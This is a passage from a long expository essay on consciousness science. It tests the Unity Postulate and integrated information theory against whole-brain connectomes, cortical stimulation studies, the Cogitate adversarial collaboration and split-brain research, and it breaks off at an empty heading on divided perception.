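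Noise alone can also move the boundary. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi took the six-unit lattice and varied only K, which sets how reliably every unit responds to its inputs. All six units form one complex when K is above about 0.775, and the lattice splits into two-unit complexes below that. The same connections are present at every K, so the six units always belong to one SCC. The refinement does not cause this split, because differentiation limits the lattice's φs only above a K of about 2.8.

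## Wiring diagrams of whole brains: how far strong connectivity reaches

Nobody can compute φs for a whole brain, but a computer can find its strongly connected components (SCCs). Biologists have now mapped several complete nervous systems neuron by neuron. In these maps, called connectomes, the Unity Postulate's wiring condition excludes almost nothing.

### One giant component

Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, assembled a nearly complete wiring diagram of the nematode worm *C. elegans* from electron microscope images. It covers 279 neurons, connected by chemical synapses and gap junctions. At a chemical synapse, one neuron releases a substance that acts on another, so each chemical connection is one arrow, 2,194 in all. A gap junction is a channel that lets current pass between two cells, and the researchers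 drew each one as a pair of arrows. With chemical synapses alone, the largest SCC has 237 neurons, two more neurons form their own SCC, and the other 40 share no loop with any other neuron. Adding the gap junctions puts 274 neurons in a single SCC. The five left out seem to have nothing in common.

The increase from 237 to 274 depends partly on the assumption that every gap junction passes current both ways. Varshney and colleagues assumed this because electron micrographs can't show whether a gap junction is one-way, and nobody had found a one-way gap junction in this worm. Under this assumption, any neuron with a gap junction to a member of the SCC automatically joins it. On the other hand, the map probably lacks many gap junctions, and adding them could enlarge the SCC but not shrink it.

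The fruit fly has a far larger brain with much sparser wiring. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Network statistics of the whole-brain connectome of Drosophila*, analysed 127,978 neurons and counted a connection only if it had at least five synapses. The chance that one neuron connects directly to another is about 1 in 6,000, yet 93.3 per cent of the neurons lie in one SCC. To see whether a few hubs held the component together, the team deleted neurons, starting with the best connected. The network split only after about 60 per cent of the neurons were gone, and then it broke into the left and right halves of the brain. Deleting the least connected neurons first never split it.

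Kopel (2026), in *Necessary conditions for a self-reading loop*, used a newer map that includes the fly's nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord, and counted every detected connection.

| Nervous system | Connections counted | Neurons | Largest SCC | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | chemical synapses | 279 | 237 | 85% |
| Worm | chemical synapses and gap junctions | 279 | 274 | 98% |
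| Fly brain | those with five or more synapses | 127,978 | about 119,400 | 93% |
| Fly brain and nerve cord | all | 146,769 | 144,122 | 98% |

Sendall's round-trip condition could exclude some distant pairs of neurons, depending on how long each step takes and how long the window is, and nobody has fixed either number for flies. In the fly's giant component, the shortest path between two neurons averages 4.42 steps and never exceeds 13, so a round trip takes about nine steps on average and at most 26. Wiring diagrams don't record how long a step takes. As a rough guide, Kopel cites measurements from one type of fly neuron, in which a synaptic current rises in about 1 millisecond and the cell membrane responds over 17 to 31 milliseconds. If each step took 10 milliseconds, the average round trip would take about 90 milliseconds and the longest no more than 260, so the whole component would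 fit within a 500-millisecond window. With a 100-millisecond window, every step would have to take less than 4 milliseconds to guarantee the same result.

Nearly all the neurons involved in anything a fly does, consciously (if it is conscious at all) or not, belong to the same SCC. This doesn't refute the postulate, which gives only a necessary condition. But almost every neuron meets that condition, so it helps very little in locating where a conscious field ends.

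Sendall can reply that a causal graph is not a wiring diagram. A synapse that transmits nothing during the integration window contributes no arrow, so a brain's graph could have fewer arrows during sleep than during wakefulness. Recordings of activity give this reply limited support. *RIKEN investigates changes in neural connections between unconscious and conscious states* (2026), a report from Japan's science and technology agency (JST), describes a study of more than 10,000 neurons in the mouse cortex. During sleep and anaesthesia, links within groups of neurons were stronger than in wakefulness, and links between groups were weaker. But weak links still count as arrows, so the groups could remain in a single SCC, and capturing the difference requires a measure of link strength.

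### Bidirectionally connected cores

Kitazono, Aoki and Oizumi (2022), in *Bidirectionally connected cores in a mouse connectome*, developed such a measure after meeting the same difficulty in the mouse. They began with evidence that signals travelling forward from the senses are not enough for conscious perception, which also needs feedback. This makes the retina easy to exclude, because it sends signals to the brain and receives none back. People who lose their retinas in adulthood also continue to have vivid visual dreams. But in the map that the researchers used, which records connections between regions across the whole mouse brain, no region is linked to the rest in only one direction. Strong connectivity therefore excludes none of them. The researchers replaced the yes-or-no test with a graded one:

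1. Divide a network into two parts. Add up the strengths of the connections running each way, and keep the smaller total. A strong link with no return scores zero.
2. Do this for every possible division into two parts. The lowest score is the strength of the network at its weakest point.
3. Call a set of regions a core if its score is above zero and higher than that of every larger set containing it.
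4. Call a core innermost if its score is also higher than that of every smaller set inside it.

The researchers call cores "complexes", but they calculate them from connection strengths alone, not from the causal power that IIT measures. A network scores above zero if and only if it is strongly connected, so every SCC with two or more members is a core, and any other core lies inside one. Within a component, the method finds nested cores that are more strongly connected. In the earlier example of two rings joined by weak links, where one unit in each ring copies the other ring one time in ten, each ring scores 0.9 and all six units together score 0.1. The six units form the outer core, and the two rings are the innermost cores.

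Twenty regions can form more than a million different sets, but Kitazono and colleagues proved that they could find every core by checking only 19 of them. Their algorithm splits the network at its weakest point, splits the pieces in the same way, and checks the sets that this produces. It can handle networks of several thousand nodes.

In the mouse, the cores with the strongest two-way connections contain regions of the isocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, the thalamus, which exchanges signals with it, and the claustrum, a thin sheet of cells beneath the cortex. The cerebellum is absent, although it has far more neurons than the cortex and dense connections to the rest of the brain. This agrees with clinical evidence that damage to the cerebellum has little effect on experience. When the researchers ignored the direction of connections, the strongest cores included various regions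 that do not directly contribute to consciousness. A standard method that progressively removes weakly connected nodes, and also ignores direction, did no better.

The comparison shows that two-way connection identifies something total connection strength misses. It is weaker evidence about consciousness, because the researchers judged the cores against regions they already presumed to be essential or irrelevant to it, and it is still disputed which cortical areas matter. The method also ranks possible boundaries without choosing one, because cores nest inside one another, a brain can have several innermost cores, and the anatomical map is the same whether the mouse is awake or asleep.

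Oizumi said in a University of Tokyo press release that the next step was to analyse networks based on activity. Taguchi, Kitazono and colleagues (2025), in *Association of Bidirectional Network Cores in the Brain with Perceptual Awareness*, did this with brain scans of 352 people at rest and during seven tasks. They drew an arrow from one region to another if the first region's past activity improved predictions of the second's. The strongest cores were mostly in the cortex and associated with sensory and motor functions. They also tended to include places where electrical stimulation changes what patients perceive, but the sample was too small for a statistically robust result.

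The time scale of these scans is a problem for using the result to support the Unity Postulate. The scanner took an image every 0.72 seconds, and the predictions used the ten previous images, which span about seven seconds. Sendall's integration window for brains is half a second at most. An arrow in these networks could therefore represent an influence far too slow to count in his causal graph.

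### A compartment in the fly's brain

In a study published in November 2026 and revised in December, Kopel looks for a boundary inside the fly's giant component. Several theories connect experience with a loop that writes a piece of information, holds it and reads it back. Kopel argues that such a loop needs a compartment, a set of neurons in which signals tend to return before they leave.

To find one, he simulates a walker that moves from neuron to neuron along the connections, more often along those with many synapses. A set of neurons qualifies if the walker usually stays in it long enough to settle, meaning that its position no longer depends on where in the set it started. In a male fly, the best candidate was the heading system of the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped structure where a patch of activity tracks the direction the fly is facing. The walker stayed there for about 9 steps and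 needed about 5 to settle. The mushroom body, which is important for memory, failed because the walker stayed for 3.5 steps and needed 16.5. The antennal lobe, which processes smells, also failed.

Kopel then preregistered the sets of neurons and five criteria, and tested them on a map he had not yet analysed, the one that includes the nerve cord. The map met all five criteria. The compartment in that map has 589 neurons, about 0.4 per cent of the SCC.

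The ratio of staying time to settling time was 1.40, only slightly above the threshold of 1.3. When Kopel counted only connections with at least five synapses, the ratio fell to 0.84 in this animal but stayed well above the threshold in the two flies he had already studied. The newer map may have missed synapses in the ellipsoid body, but nobody has checked. The walker's movement also doesn't depend on whether a synapse excites or inhibits. The heading system still qualified when the walker could use only excitatory connections, but in a simple linear model with both kinds, no set qualified when all connections counted.

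Kopel proposes silencing about 30 particular neurons in a fly. This breaks the compartment in all three maps, so the fly should lose its sense of heading in the dark. If the heading signal persists and no other suitable compartment remains, the condition fails for this circuit.

He does not claim that the compartment is conscious, and it would make a strange boundary for a unified field. A fly whose experience was limited to the compartment would sense which way it was facing but smell nothing, unless the heading system also carried information about odours. The result shows that a wiring-based search can find a much smaller set than the SCC, and that the outcome depends on what the theorist requires of the loops.

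### Loops through the body and the world

These connectomes include only neurons, but a causal graph can extend beyond the nervous system. *Mesoscopic Organization Reveals the Constraints Governing Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* divides the worm's neurons into an SCC, an inward group that can send signals to it, and an outward group that can only receive signals from it. A neuron in the outward group may still drive a muscle that bends the worm, and the movement changes what its sensory neurons detect. If that happens within the integration window, the outward neuron, the muscle and the sensory neurons all join the SCC, along with whatever the worm is pushing against.

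The retina, the clearest exclusion in the mouse study, joins the SCC in the same way. The brain sends the retina no signals, but it moves the eyes about three times a second in humans, and each movement changes the light that falls on the retina. Conversation also puts two people's brains in one SCC. A listener frowns, the speaker sees it and changes tone, and the listener hears the change, sometimes within half a second.

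Fekete, van Leeuwen and Edelman (2016), in *System, Subsystem, Hive*, describe three such difficulties for any measure that assigns a physical system a degree of consciousness. A measure that counts a brain as conscious will also tend to count many of its parts (the system/subsystem problem), the brain together with irrelevant additions (the embodiment problem), and groups of conscious individuals (the hive mind problem). Strong connectivity raises all three, because a giant SCC contains many smaller strongly connected sets and can include a steering wheel or the people in a conversation.

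They see three options: abandon such measures, accept a proliferation of minds, or add constraints. They choose to add constraints, and begin by separating what belongs to a system from what only maintains the conditions it needs to work. If a brain in a vat could sustain its normal activity with a simple supply of nutrients, the body would be part of those conditions. If the vat had to imitate the body's chemistry from moment to moment, in response to what the brain did, then bodily processes would belong in the equations that describe consciousness. Switching a part off doesn't always show whether it belongs to the system. Without the brain stem a person loses consciousness, but this could be because the brain stem contributes to experience or because it keeps the rest of the brain running.

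They apply the same distinction to a swarm of bees, imagining that all but one are replaced with holograms of their recorded dances. If the remaining bee's brain still follows the same dynamics, the other bees are only inputs, and a hive mind explains nothing more. If the other bees' presence changes the rules by which its brain works, perhaps through a chemical signal, a hive mind becomes a serious possibility.

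They therefore propose that consciousness should depend on what they call a systemic property. Every part of the system must make a difference to the property, and the system must not itself be a part that makes a difference to such a property of a larger system. If consciousness depends on a systemic property and the body contributes nothing to it, adding the body to the model doesn't change the property's value. Fekete and colleagues doubt that IIT's measure qualifies, because it applies to a system in one momentary state. No one has shown that the winning complex couldn't jump between separate parts of the cortex as a person goes from watching a film to discussing it.

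### Keeping the world out

A defender of the Unity Postulate would not solve the boundary problem by restricting the graph to neurons. The worm's component would then stop at 274 members and the steering wheel would be excluded, but only because the nodes were chosen before any test of connectivity, with no explanation of why they are the right ones. The restriction would also exclude an electronic implant that did exactly the work of the neurons it replaced. Shortening the integration window would not solve the problem either. A window of 100 milliseconds would break the loop through eye movements, but a stretch reflex can run from the spinal cord to a muscle and back in less time.

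The hologram test suggests a more principled restriction, but it would also count one half of the brain as an input to the other. If a driver's senses received a perfect recording of everything they would have received from the road, the driver's brain would go through the same states, so the car counts as an input. Likewise, the right hemisphere would go through the same states if it received a recording of every signal the left hemisphere would have sent. Fekete and colleagues require a comparison across all possible inputs, and they acknowledge that what counts as an interaction depends on the model. A theory of consciousness therefore has to explain why the hemispheres interact while the car is an input to the driver.

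Sendall's own answer is functional adequacy. His kernel is the smallest adequate structure, and the driver's brain is still adequate without the car, so the kernel would leave the car out. But the same reasoning excludes too much of the brain. People who have had a hemisphere removed remain conscious, so one hemisphere is apparently adequate, and a healthy brain might contain two kernels and a field confined to one half. A defender can avoid this by dropping the demand for the smallest structure, but then needs another reason to exclude the car.

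Weighing connections by strength is the most promising reply. About a million nerve fibres carry signals from each eye to the brain, but the brain acts on the scene through a limited set of muscles, so the loop through the world is narrow on the way out. Kitazono and colleagues total the connection strengths in each direction and keep only the smaller total, so a division between brain and world would score low for the same reason that a division between two weakly linked rings does.

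This method requires comparing the strength of a synapse with the strength of a beam of light, but provides no common unit for them. It also turns a yes-or-no condition into a matter of degree, so theorists need a rule for choosing among nested sets. IIT's exclusion postulate is one such rule, and the theory's proponents expect it to pick out a set in the posterior cortex.

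## Cortex, cerebellum and sleep: where the theory puts the boundary in a human brain

Tononi and Boly conjecture that the main complex in people lies mostly in the posterior-central cortex, a region towards the back of the head that includes the areas for sight, hearing and touch. The cerebellum, much of the prefrontal cortex and the nerves from the sense organs would influence experience without being part of its substrate. Nobody has calculated φs for any of these regions, and Tononi and Boly infer from anatomy which set of units would have the highest φs.

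### Why four times the neurons are not enough

Widespread damage to the posterior-central cortex can affect experience directly, unlike damage to the cerebellum, which has about four times as many neurons as the whole cortex. Tononi and Boly attribute the difference to wiring. Many posterior areas form maps. In the visual cortex, for example, neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring points in the visual field. Short sideways connections join the neurons of each map into a grid. Connections between maps let each neuron combine signals from several neurons below it and send its own to several above. A high φs requires that any cut through this lattice sever many working connections, as it does here. It also requires that different states of the whole have different causes and effects, which they do because the neurons are highly specialised.

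The cerebellum consists of small zones that work largely independently, and signals pass through each zone in one direction. A cut between two zones severs almost no connections, so adding zones adds neurons without adding integration.

However, the cerebellum also exchanges signals with the cortex, so the two belong to one strongly connected component (SCC) and the Unity Postulate does not separate them. Tononi and Boly argue that a long loop that leaves the complex and returns to it is much easier to cut than the lattice, so adding the loop to the complex would greatly lower φs. The two weakly linked rings behaved the same way.

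The case for excluding the prefrontal cortex is weaker. Prefrontal areas have at least as many connections as posterior ones, but the local connections in many of them appear to form separate modules, and Tononi and Boly expect fault lines between the modules to lower φs. Both regions are richly connected, however, and nobody can calculate φs for either. If φs were only slightly higher for the posterior cortex than for the whole cortex, a modest correction to the anatomical data could bring the frontal lobes inside the boundary.

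### Pathways in and out

A pathway that only brings signals in, such as the optic nerve, can't belong to the complex, because any set that includes it is not strongly connected and has a φs of zero. The same is true of a pathway that only carries commands out to the muscles. Loops through the basal ganglia, structures beneath the cortex that help to select actions, do return to the cortex, but Tononi and Boly exclude them for the same reason as the loops through the cerebellum. Their reasoning would also exclude the driver's car, since the loop through it is another long cycle that begins and ends in the cortex. IIT therefore gives a reason for leaving out the car, which the Unity Postulate lacks, although nobody has measured how much such a loop would lower φs.

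Proponents count the blood supply and the systems that keep the brain aroused as background conditions, which the complex needs but does not include. Damage to these can cause loss of consciousness just as damage to the complex can, as the brain stem showed, so Tononi and Boly propose a sharper criterion, under which every unit of the main complex contributes directly to experience and nothing outside it does. Even silent neurons contribute, provided they could still fire. A colour area that is quiet while someone watches a black-and-white film would contribute to the experience, but the same area would not if a drug had disabled it, even though it would be just as quiet. This prediction is distinctive because researchers more usually tie conscious contents to active neurons.

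The criterion has two exemptions. A posterior neuron may not contribute to experience if its causes and effects don't fit the state of the whole complex. This may happen when each eye sees a different picture and the person experiences only one, while some neurons still respond to the other. A change in a neuron's firing may also be too fine to matter. If the units of the complex were minicolumns (narrow columns of neurons) that updated every 30 milliseconds, one neuron could fire differently without changing any unit's state. Altering a posterior neuron's firing without changing experience would therefore not refute the claim about the boundary.

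### Stimulating the cortex in waking and sleep

The cortex keeps its connections and stays active in dreamless sleep, so wiring can't explain why consciousness fades. Proponents of IIT look instead at how neurons respond. *Eyes Open on Sleep and Wake* describes a 2005 experiment in which Marcello Massimini, Tononi and colleagues tested this with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). A coil on the scalp delivers a magnetic pulse of about a millisecond, which induces a current in the cortex below and makes neurons fire without sensory input. The team stimulated the front part of the right premotor cortex, which is involved in planning movement, and recorded the response with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp.

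When participants were awake, a fast response under the coil led to slower waves that spread to connected areas several centimetres away. In non-REM sleep, the first response was stronger but soon died out near the coil.

The proposed mechanism is bistability. In slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage of non-REM sleep, a neuron that becomes active soon falls silent for tens to hundreds of milliseconds, which is called an OFF-period. Most inputs then lead to the same outcome, so little about the cause can be inferred from a neuron's response, and both intrinsic and integrated information collapse. Tononi and Boly cite recordings from people with epilepsy in which electrical stimulation of the cortex during wakefulness set off a chain of activity that kept a fixed timing relative to the pulse. During slow-wave sleep, stimulation set off a slow wave and an OFF-period, after which activity resumed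 but was no longer in step with the pulse. *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain* (Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues, 2018) describes similar OFF-periods in patients who were awake but unresponsive after brain injury.

Waking and sleep differ in many ways besides consciousness. *Consciousness and cortical responsiveness* reports a study that removed this confound by stimulating people with pulses only during non-REM sleep, then waking them and asking whether they had been dreaming. When sleepers reported no experience, the pulse had produced a larger negative wave, which is a sign of bistability, and a response that kept its timing for a shorter period. The larger the negative wave, the fewer words people used to describe their dreams.

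These experiments give the Unity Postulate its best support from human brains. OFF-periods can last as long as Sendall's integration window, which is long enough to break the causal graph of a sleeping cortex into several components. But, like the recordings from sleeping mice, the experiments show only that influence between areas weakens, not that strong connectivity is lost.

### An index of complexity

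Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) quantified the contrast with the perturbational complexity index (PCI). They stimulated the cortex and made a table of ones and zeros showing whether the response at each place and moment rose clearly above the background. They then used a compression algorithm to measure how far the table could be shortened, and scaled the result so that complex responses score close to 1. The index is high only when the response is both widespread and varied. A response that stays under the coil compresses well because most of the table is zeros, and a slow wave that sweeps across the whole cortex compresses well because every place does much the same thing.

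Anaesthetics provide a useful test because unresponsive people are not always unconscious. According to *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, propofol and xenon produce an unconscious state that resembles non-REM sleep, while people given ketamine can have experiences without responding. Tononi and Boly report that PCI is low in sleep and anaesthesia without dreams, but high in dreaming sleep and during vivid dreams under ketamine. PCI therefore matches what people later report experiencing rather than how they behaved at the time.

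In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016), Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues tested the index on 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries, who could report whether they had been conscious. A cut-off of 0.31 separated every conscious case from every unconscious one. The researchers then applied it to patients who could not communicate. Of 38 in a minimally conscious state, who show inconsistent but definite signs of awareness, 36 scored above the cut-off, a sensitivity of 94.7 per cent. So did 9 of 43 patients who showed no sign of awareness.

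Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, tested the index independently and found a similar pattern. Eleven of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 unresponsive ones scored above the cut-off. Doctors can't yet tell whether the bedside examination missed consciousness in the unresponsive patients with high scores or the index is wrong about them, because the index was validated against people's reports and these patients can't give any.

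### Why nobody can measure φs in a brain

Calculating φs exactly requires the probability of every next state from every possible current state. Thirty on/off units have about a billion states, and 100 units have more than 10³⁰. In a living brain, an experimenter would have to put the units into each state many times and record what followed. They would then have to repeat the calculation for every candidate set, permitted cut and grain. Tononi and Boly accept that PCI is only a "crude proxy" for the brain's capacity for integrated information.

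Researchers compute PCI by averaging the responses to many pulses, typically more than 100, whereas φs belongs to a single state. They also don't divide the system and test what is lost, as φs requires. Suppose a pulse set off a cascade through many specialised areas, none of which sent anything back. The response could be widespread and varied enough for a high PCI, yet φs for the whole would be zero because the areas would not be strongly connected. PCI does not test for loops, although it may well rise and fall with φs in real cortex, where most connections have return routes.

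PCI is also too coarse to locate the boundary. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review by an international expert group, says that a typical coil's field stays above half its peak over an area of 8 to 12 square centimetres. The pulse affects superficial cortex more strongly than deeper structures, and stimulating severely damaged tissue may produce no response. Even a perfect recording would give one score for the whole cortex, which would be compatible with a main complex confined to the posterior areas or one that also included the frontal lobes.

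Other theories predict much of the same evidence. Global workspace theory needs long-range recurrent signalling, so its proponents also expect unconscious brains to respond locally and simply. *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity* lists several major theories that correctly predicted a loss of connectivity in sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury, but it also reports a result that is hard for all these theories to explain. Stimulating the prefrontal cortex of anaesthetised rats with a drug that mimics the neurotransmitter acetylcholine restored wakefulness, while stimulating the parietal cortex did not, and the usual EEG measures of connectivity and complexity didn't reflect this difference. Those measures came from ongoing activity, whereas PCI depends on the response to a pulse, so the result doesn't refute PCI. It does weaken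 the argument that consciousness is lost because cortical connectivity drops.

Researchers can also predict awareness without any theory of integration. In *Quantifying arousal and awareness in altered states of consciousness*, a deep-learning system scored awareness from brain recordings. Its scores correlated with PCI at 0.87 in sleep, 0.89 in anaesthesia and 0.77 in brain-injured patients. PCI thus works well as an indicator, but this can't establish that φs underlies it.

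### The Cogitate test

The Cogitate Consortium brought together proponents of IIT and of global neuronal workspace theory, along with researchers committed to neither, to test the theories against each other. The two camps agreed on the predictions and the criteria for failure in advance, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, in *Nature*) reports results from 256 participants. Of these, 120 had functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen; 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields of brain activity; and 34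 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull.

Participants saw faces, objects, letters and made-up letter shapes, each shown clearly for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They watched for a few target images, so most pictures needed no response, and half belonged to categories irrelevant to the task. In a separate experiment, a surprise memory test confirmed that people had consciously seen the irrelevant pictures too. The researchers asked where the brain held information about a picture, whether the activity lasted as long as the picture was on screen, and which areas synchronised.

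| Question | IIT's prediction | Workspace prediction | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the content? | Mostly posterior; prefrontal signals add nothing | Prefrontal cortex carries it too | Category in both; orientation reliably only in posterior areas |
| How does it last? | Sustained posterior activity | Prefrontal bursts when the picture appears and disappears | Some sustained posterior activity; prefrontal burst at the start only |
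| Which areas synchronise? | High-level and early visual areas, throughout | Visual areas and prefrontal cortex, briefly | Neither, on the measure agreed in advance |

With the implanted electrodes, a classifier could tell faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy from posterior activity and about 70 per cent from prefrontal activity, against 50 per cent for guessing. Adding the prefrontal signals to the posterior ones didn't improve accuracy. This fits IIT, but it also fits workspace theory, in which prefrontal neurons broadcast information without adding any. Proponents of IIT had rated the prediction non-critical, because the information an outside observer can read from a region differs from the causal power the region has over itself. A decoder therefore can't show that the prefrontal cortex lies outside the complex.

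IIT passed the agreed test on duration, but only 25 of 657 posterior electrodes recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture, including 8 of the 53 that responded selectively to faces. Information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, although people still saw the face. Workspace theory did worse, since none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the pair of bursts it predicted. The same method did find that pattern at 10 electrodes elsewhere.

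The most direct challenge to IIT came from the results on synchronisation. IIT's proponents had predicted that areas selective for faces or objects would stay synchronised with the early visual areas, V1 and V2, for as long as the picture was visible. They expected this in the gamma band, fast rhythms that closely track neuronal firing. The researchers found synchrony only in slower rhythms. It lasted less than 0.75 seconds and was mostly a by-product of the response to the picture's appearance. Using a second, exploratory measure, they found gamma-band links between object-selective areas and V1/V2, but these were also brief.

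The evidence that the synchrony was really absent is modest. Only 12 electrodes were in V1 or V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and the recordings from inside the skull were at most 4.9 times as likely if the synchrony was absent as if it was present. The MEG data, which cover the whole head, also favoured absence, but MEG has poorer spatial resolution. The consortium accepted that the sparse sampling might explain the result, but argued that no earlier study had given the prediction a better chance.

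A proponent could reply that φs depends on how areas would affect each other under intervention, and that synchrony is only a sign of this. The theory also allows silent areas to contribute to experience. But the proponents chose the prediction and agreed beforehand that its failure would count against them, so by making this reply they would give up one of the few ways to test their anatomical claims. The Unity Postulate is harder to challenge with such data, because it requires only that areas be able to influence one another within the window, and brief synchrony doesn't show that this ability lapses afterwards.

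The results also bear on theories that weren't being tested. Recurrent processing theory, which holds that local feedback in sensory areas makes contents conscious, shares IIT's prediction that conscious content is in posterior cortex, and related theories may share its prediction about duration. Higher-order theories on which the prefrontal cortex supplies conscious content share the workspace prediction that failed. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) conclude in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* that an adversarial test counts against a class of predictions rather than a theory. This is bad for IIT, because it passed where its rivals agree with it and failed on sustained synchrony, its most distinctive prediction.

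### Have the theories earned their keep?

Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, neuroscientists at Western University in Ontario, take the episode as evidence that theories of this kind have contributed little. They argued this in *Neuron* in October 2026, in an article called *Have Grand Theories of Consciousness Earned Their Keep?* Highfield (2026) reports in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* that they point out that the Cogitate results challenged predictions on both sides and left both theories largely intact. They think this was to be expected, because the core claims of such theories are often "too vague, too flexible, or too metaphysical to fail decisively". Proponents can then treat a failed prediction as a problem of implementation, and contrary data as marking the limits of where the theory applies.

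Goodale and Owen's main example of progress without a grand theory is Owen's own work. Twenty years earlier, his team had asked a patient in a vegetative state, awake but with no outward sign of awareness, to imagine playing tennis or walking around her home. Her brain responded as healthy volunteers' brains did. Later studies used these tasks to let some patients answer yes or no. Goodale and Owen argue that this work came from a practical clinical question and careful experiments, and that no grand theory had predicted it.

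The charge that IIT is too flexible fits its anatomical claims well. The Cogitate Consortium acknowledged at the outset that theorists could revise the proposed biology and keep the mathematics. They can call a neuron that fails to contribute incongruent or too small, and call an area that proves essential a background condition. *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, a comment whose many signatories include Goodale and Owen, goes further and argues that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle. That seems too strong, since the theory makes definite predictions about small networks, for which exact calculations are possible. But small networks can't report whether they have experiences, and the brains of people, who can, are too large for these calculations.

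Proponents of IIT reply by pointing to the theory's explanations and some successful predictions. They explain why damage to the cerebellum spares consciousness and why consciousness fades in sleep while the cortex stays active, but both facts were known before the theory. PCI is a stronger reply to Goodale and Owen, because a theoretical idea led to a test that doctors can use on patients who can't speak. But PCI came from the general idea that consciousness needs a response that is both integrated and varied, not from the exclusion postulate or the details of φs, which fix the boundary.

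Tononi and Boly also offer evidence about the quality of experience. They argue that experienced space feels extended because the main complex is largely made of grids, and that changing the connections in a grid should change the experience even if activity stays the same. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly flashed two nearby spots together to strengthen the connections between the places in the cortex that respond to them. Afterwards, people perceived a smaller distance between two untrained spots that were set farther apart. The result matches a surprising prediction, but Tononi and Boly only presume that the activity was unchanged. It would also fit any theory in which connections within visual cortex shape perceived distance.

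Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, defends the Cogitate exercise, saying it brought the theories into sharper focus. The exercise was unusual. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) cites a survey of experiments in the field, of which only 15 per cent ended up challenging a theory and 7 per cent tested more than one. So the theories may have survived as much because researchers have seldom tried to refute them as because they are vague.

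*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further adversarial test in monkeys and mice, with Tononi among the researchers. Researchers can record single neurons in animal studies, which they could not do in the human study. But monkeys and mice can't describe what they experience, and Tononi and Boly hold that the evidence for IIT must ultimately come from adults who can. The most informative reports about where one field ends come from people who have had surgery to disconnect their cerebral hemispheres.

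## Split brains: one conscious field or two

Surgeons first cut the corpus callosum to treat severe epilepsy in the early 1940s. It is the largest bundle of nerve fibres between the two hemispheres, with 200 to 250 million fibres, and cutting it stops a seizure on one side from spreading to the other. The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* describes patients who, once recovered, talk and behave much as before, keep the same IQ and notice no obvious change in how they perceive the world. Philosophers and neuroscientists have argued about whether such a person still has one conscious field since the 1960s, when Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga, at the California Institute of Technology, found ways to present things to one hemisphere at a time.

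Their method relies on the brain's crossed wiring. Whatever lies to the left of the point a person is looking at goes first to the right hemisphere, and whatever lies to the right goes to the left hemisphere. Each hemisphere also feels and controls mainly the opposite hand, and in most people only the left can speak. An intact corpus callosum shares the information, so the arrangement makes little difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a split-brain patient who looks at the middle of the word TAXABLE, with TAX on the left and ABLE on the right. The patient says the word is "able" but usually writes "tax" when asked to write it with the left hand. Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, reports a similar example from Michael Miller, a psychologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. A patient with closed eyes and a comb in the left hand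 can't name it, but will run it through their hair if told to use it.

Access unity has failed in these patients, because the system that speaks can't use what the right hemisphere sees or feels. Phenomenal unity is harder to test, and researchers mostly have to use such failures to infer whether it is present.

### What the postulate and IIT imply

The operation removes most of the arrows between the hemispheres, but smaller bundles such as the anterior commissure usually survive, and both hemispheres stay connected to structures beneath the cortex. One route in each direction is enough to keep the hemispheres in a single strongly connected component (SCC).

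The surviving routes may also be fast enough for the round-trip version of the Unity Postulate. *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy*, a 2022 meta-analysis, pools fifty years of data, including experiments in which people press a button when a light flashes on one side. After a complete cut, patients take an estimated 36 to 61 milliseconds longer when one hemisphere sees the flash and the other controls the hand. If that is the time a signal needs to cross, a return trip takes roughly 73 to 123 milliseconds, which fits within all but the shortest windows that Sendall allows. But the hemisphere that sees the flash may sometimes move the hand on its own side, in which case no signal crosses between the hemispheres.

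The postulate is therefore consistent with either one or two fields in a split brain, because it rules out only a field that extends beyond a component. Even if everyone agreed on how many fields these patients have, the answer would neither support nor refute the postulate.

IIT makes a more definite prediction. Tononi's *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004) describes a simple model in which "callosal" connections join two sets of units into one main complex. Cutting those connections leaves two smaller complexes in its place. A third, with much lower integrated information, still contains both hemispheres and a "subcortical" element that gives them common input, so Tononi could say that in a sense the hemispheres remained one entity. The exclusion postulate, which the theory's proponents added later, rules out this third complex, just as it ruled out the whole formed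 by the two weakly linked rings.

IIT implies two fields after a complete cut, provided that each hemisphere has a higher φs than the whole. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, argue that under IIT, if traffic across the callosum fell gradually, a tiny further reduction would at some point suddenly split one experience into two. Nobody can calculate φs for a hemisphere, so nobody can predict how many fibres would remain at that point.

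### Divided perception, unified responses

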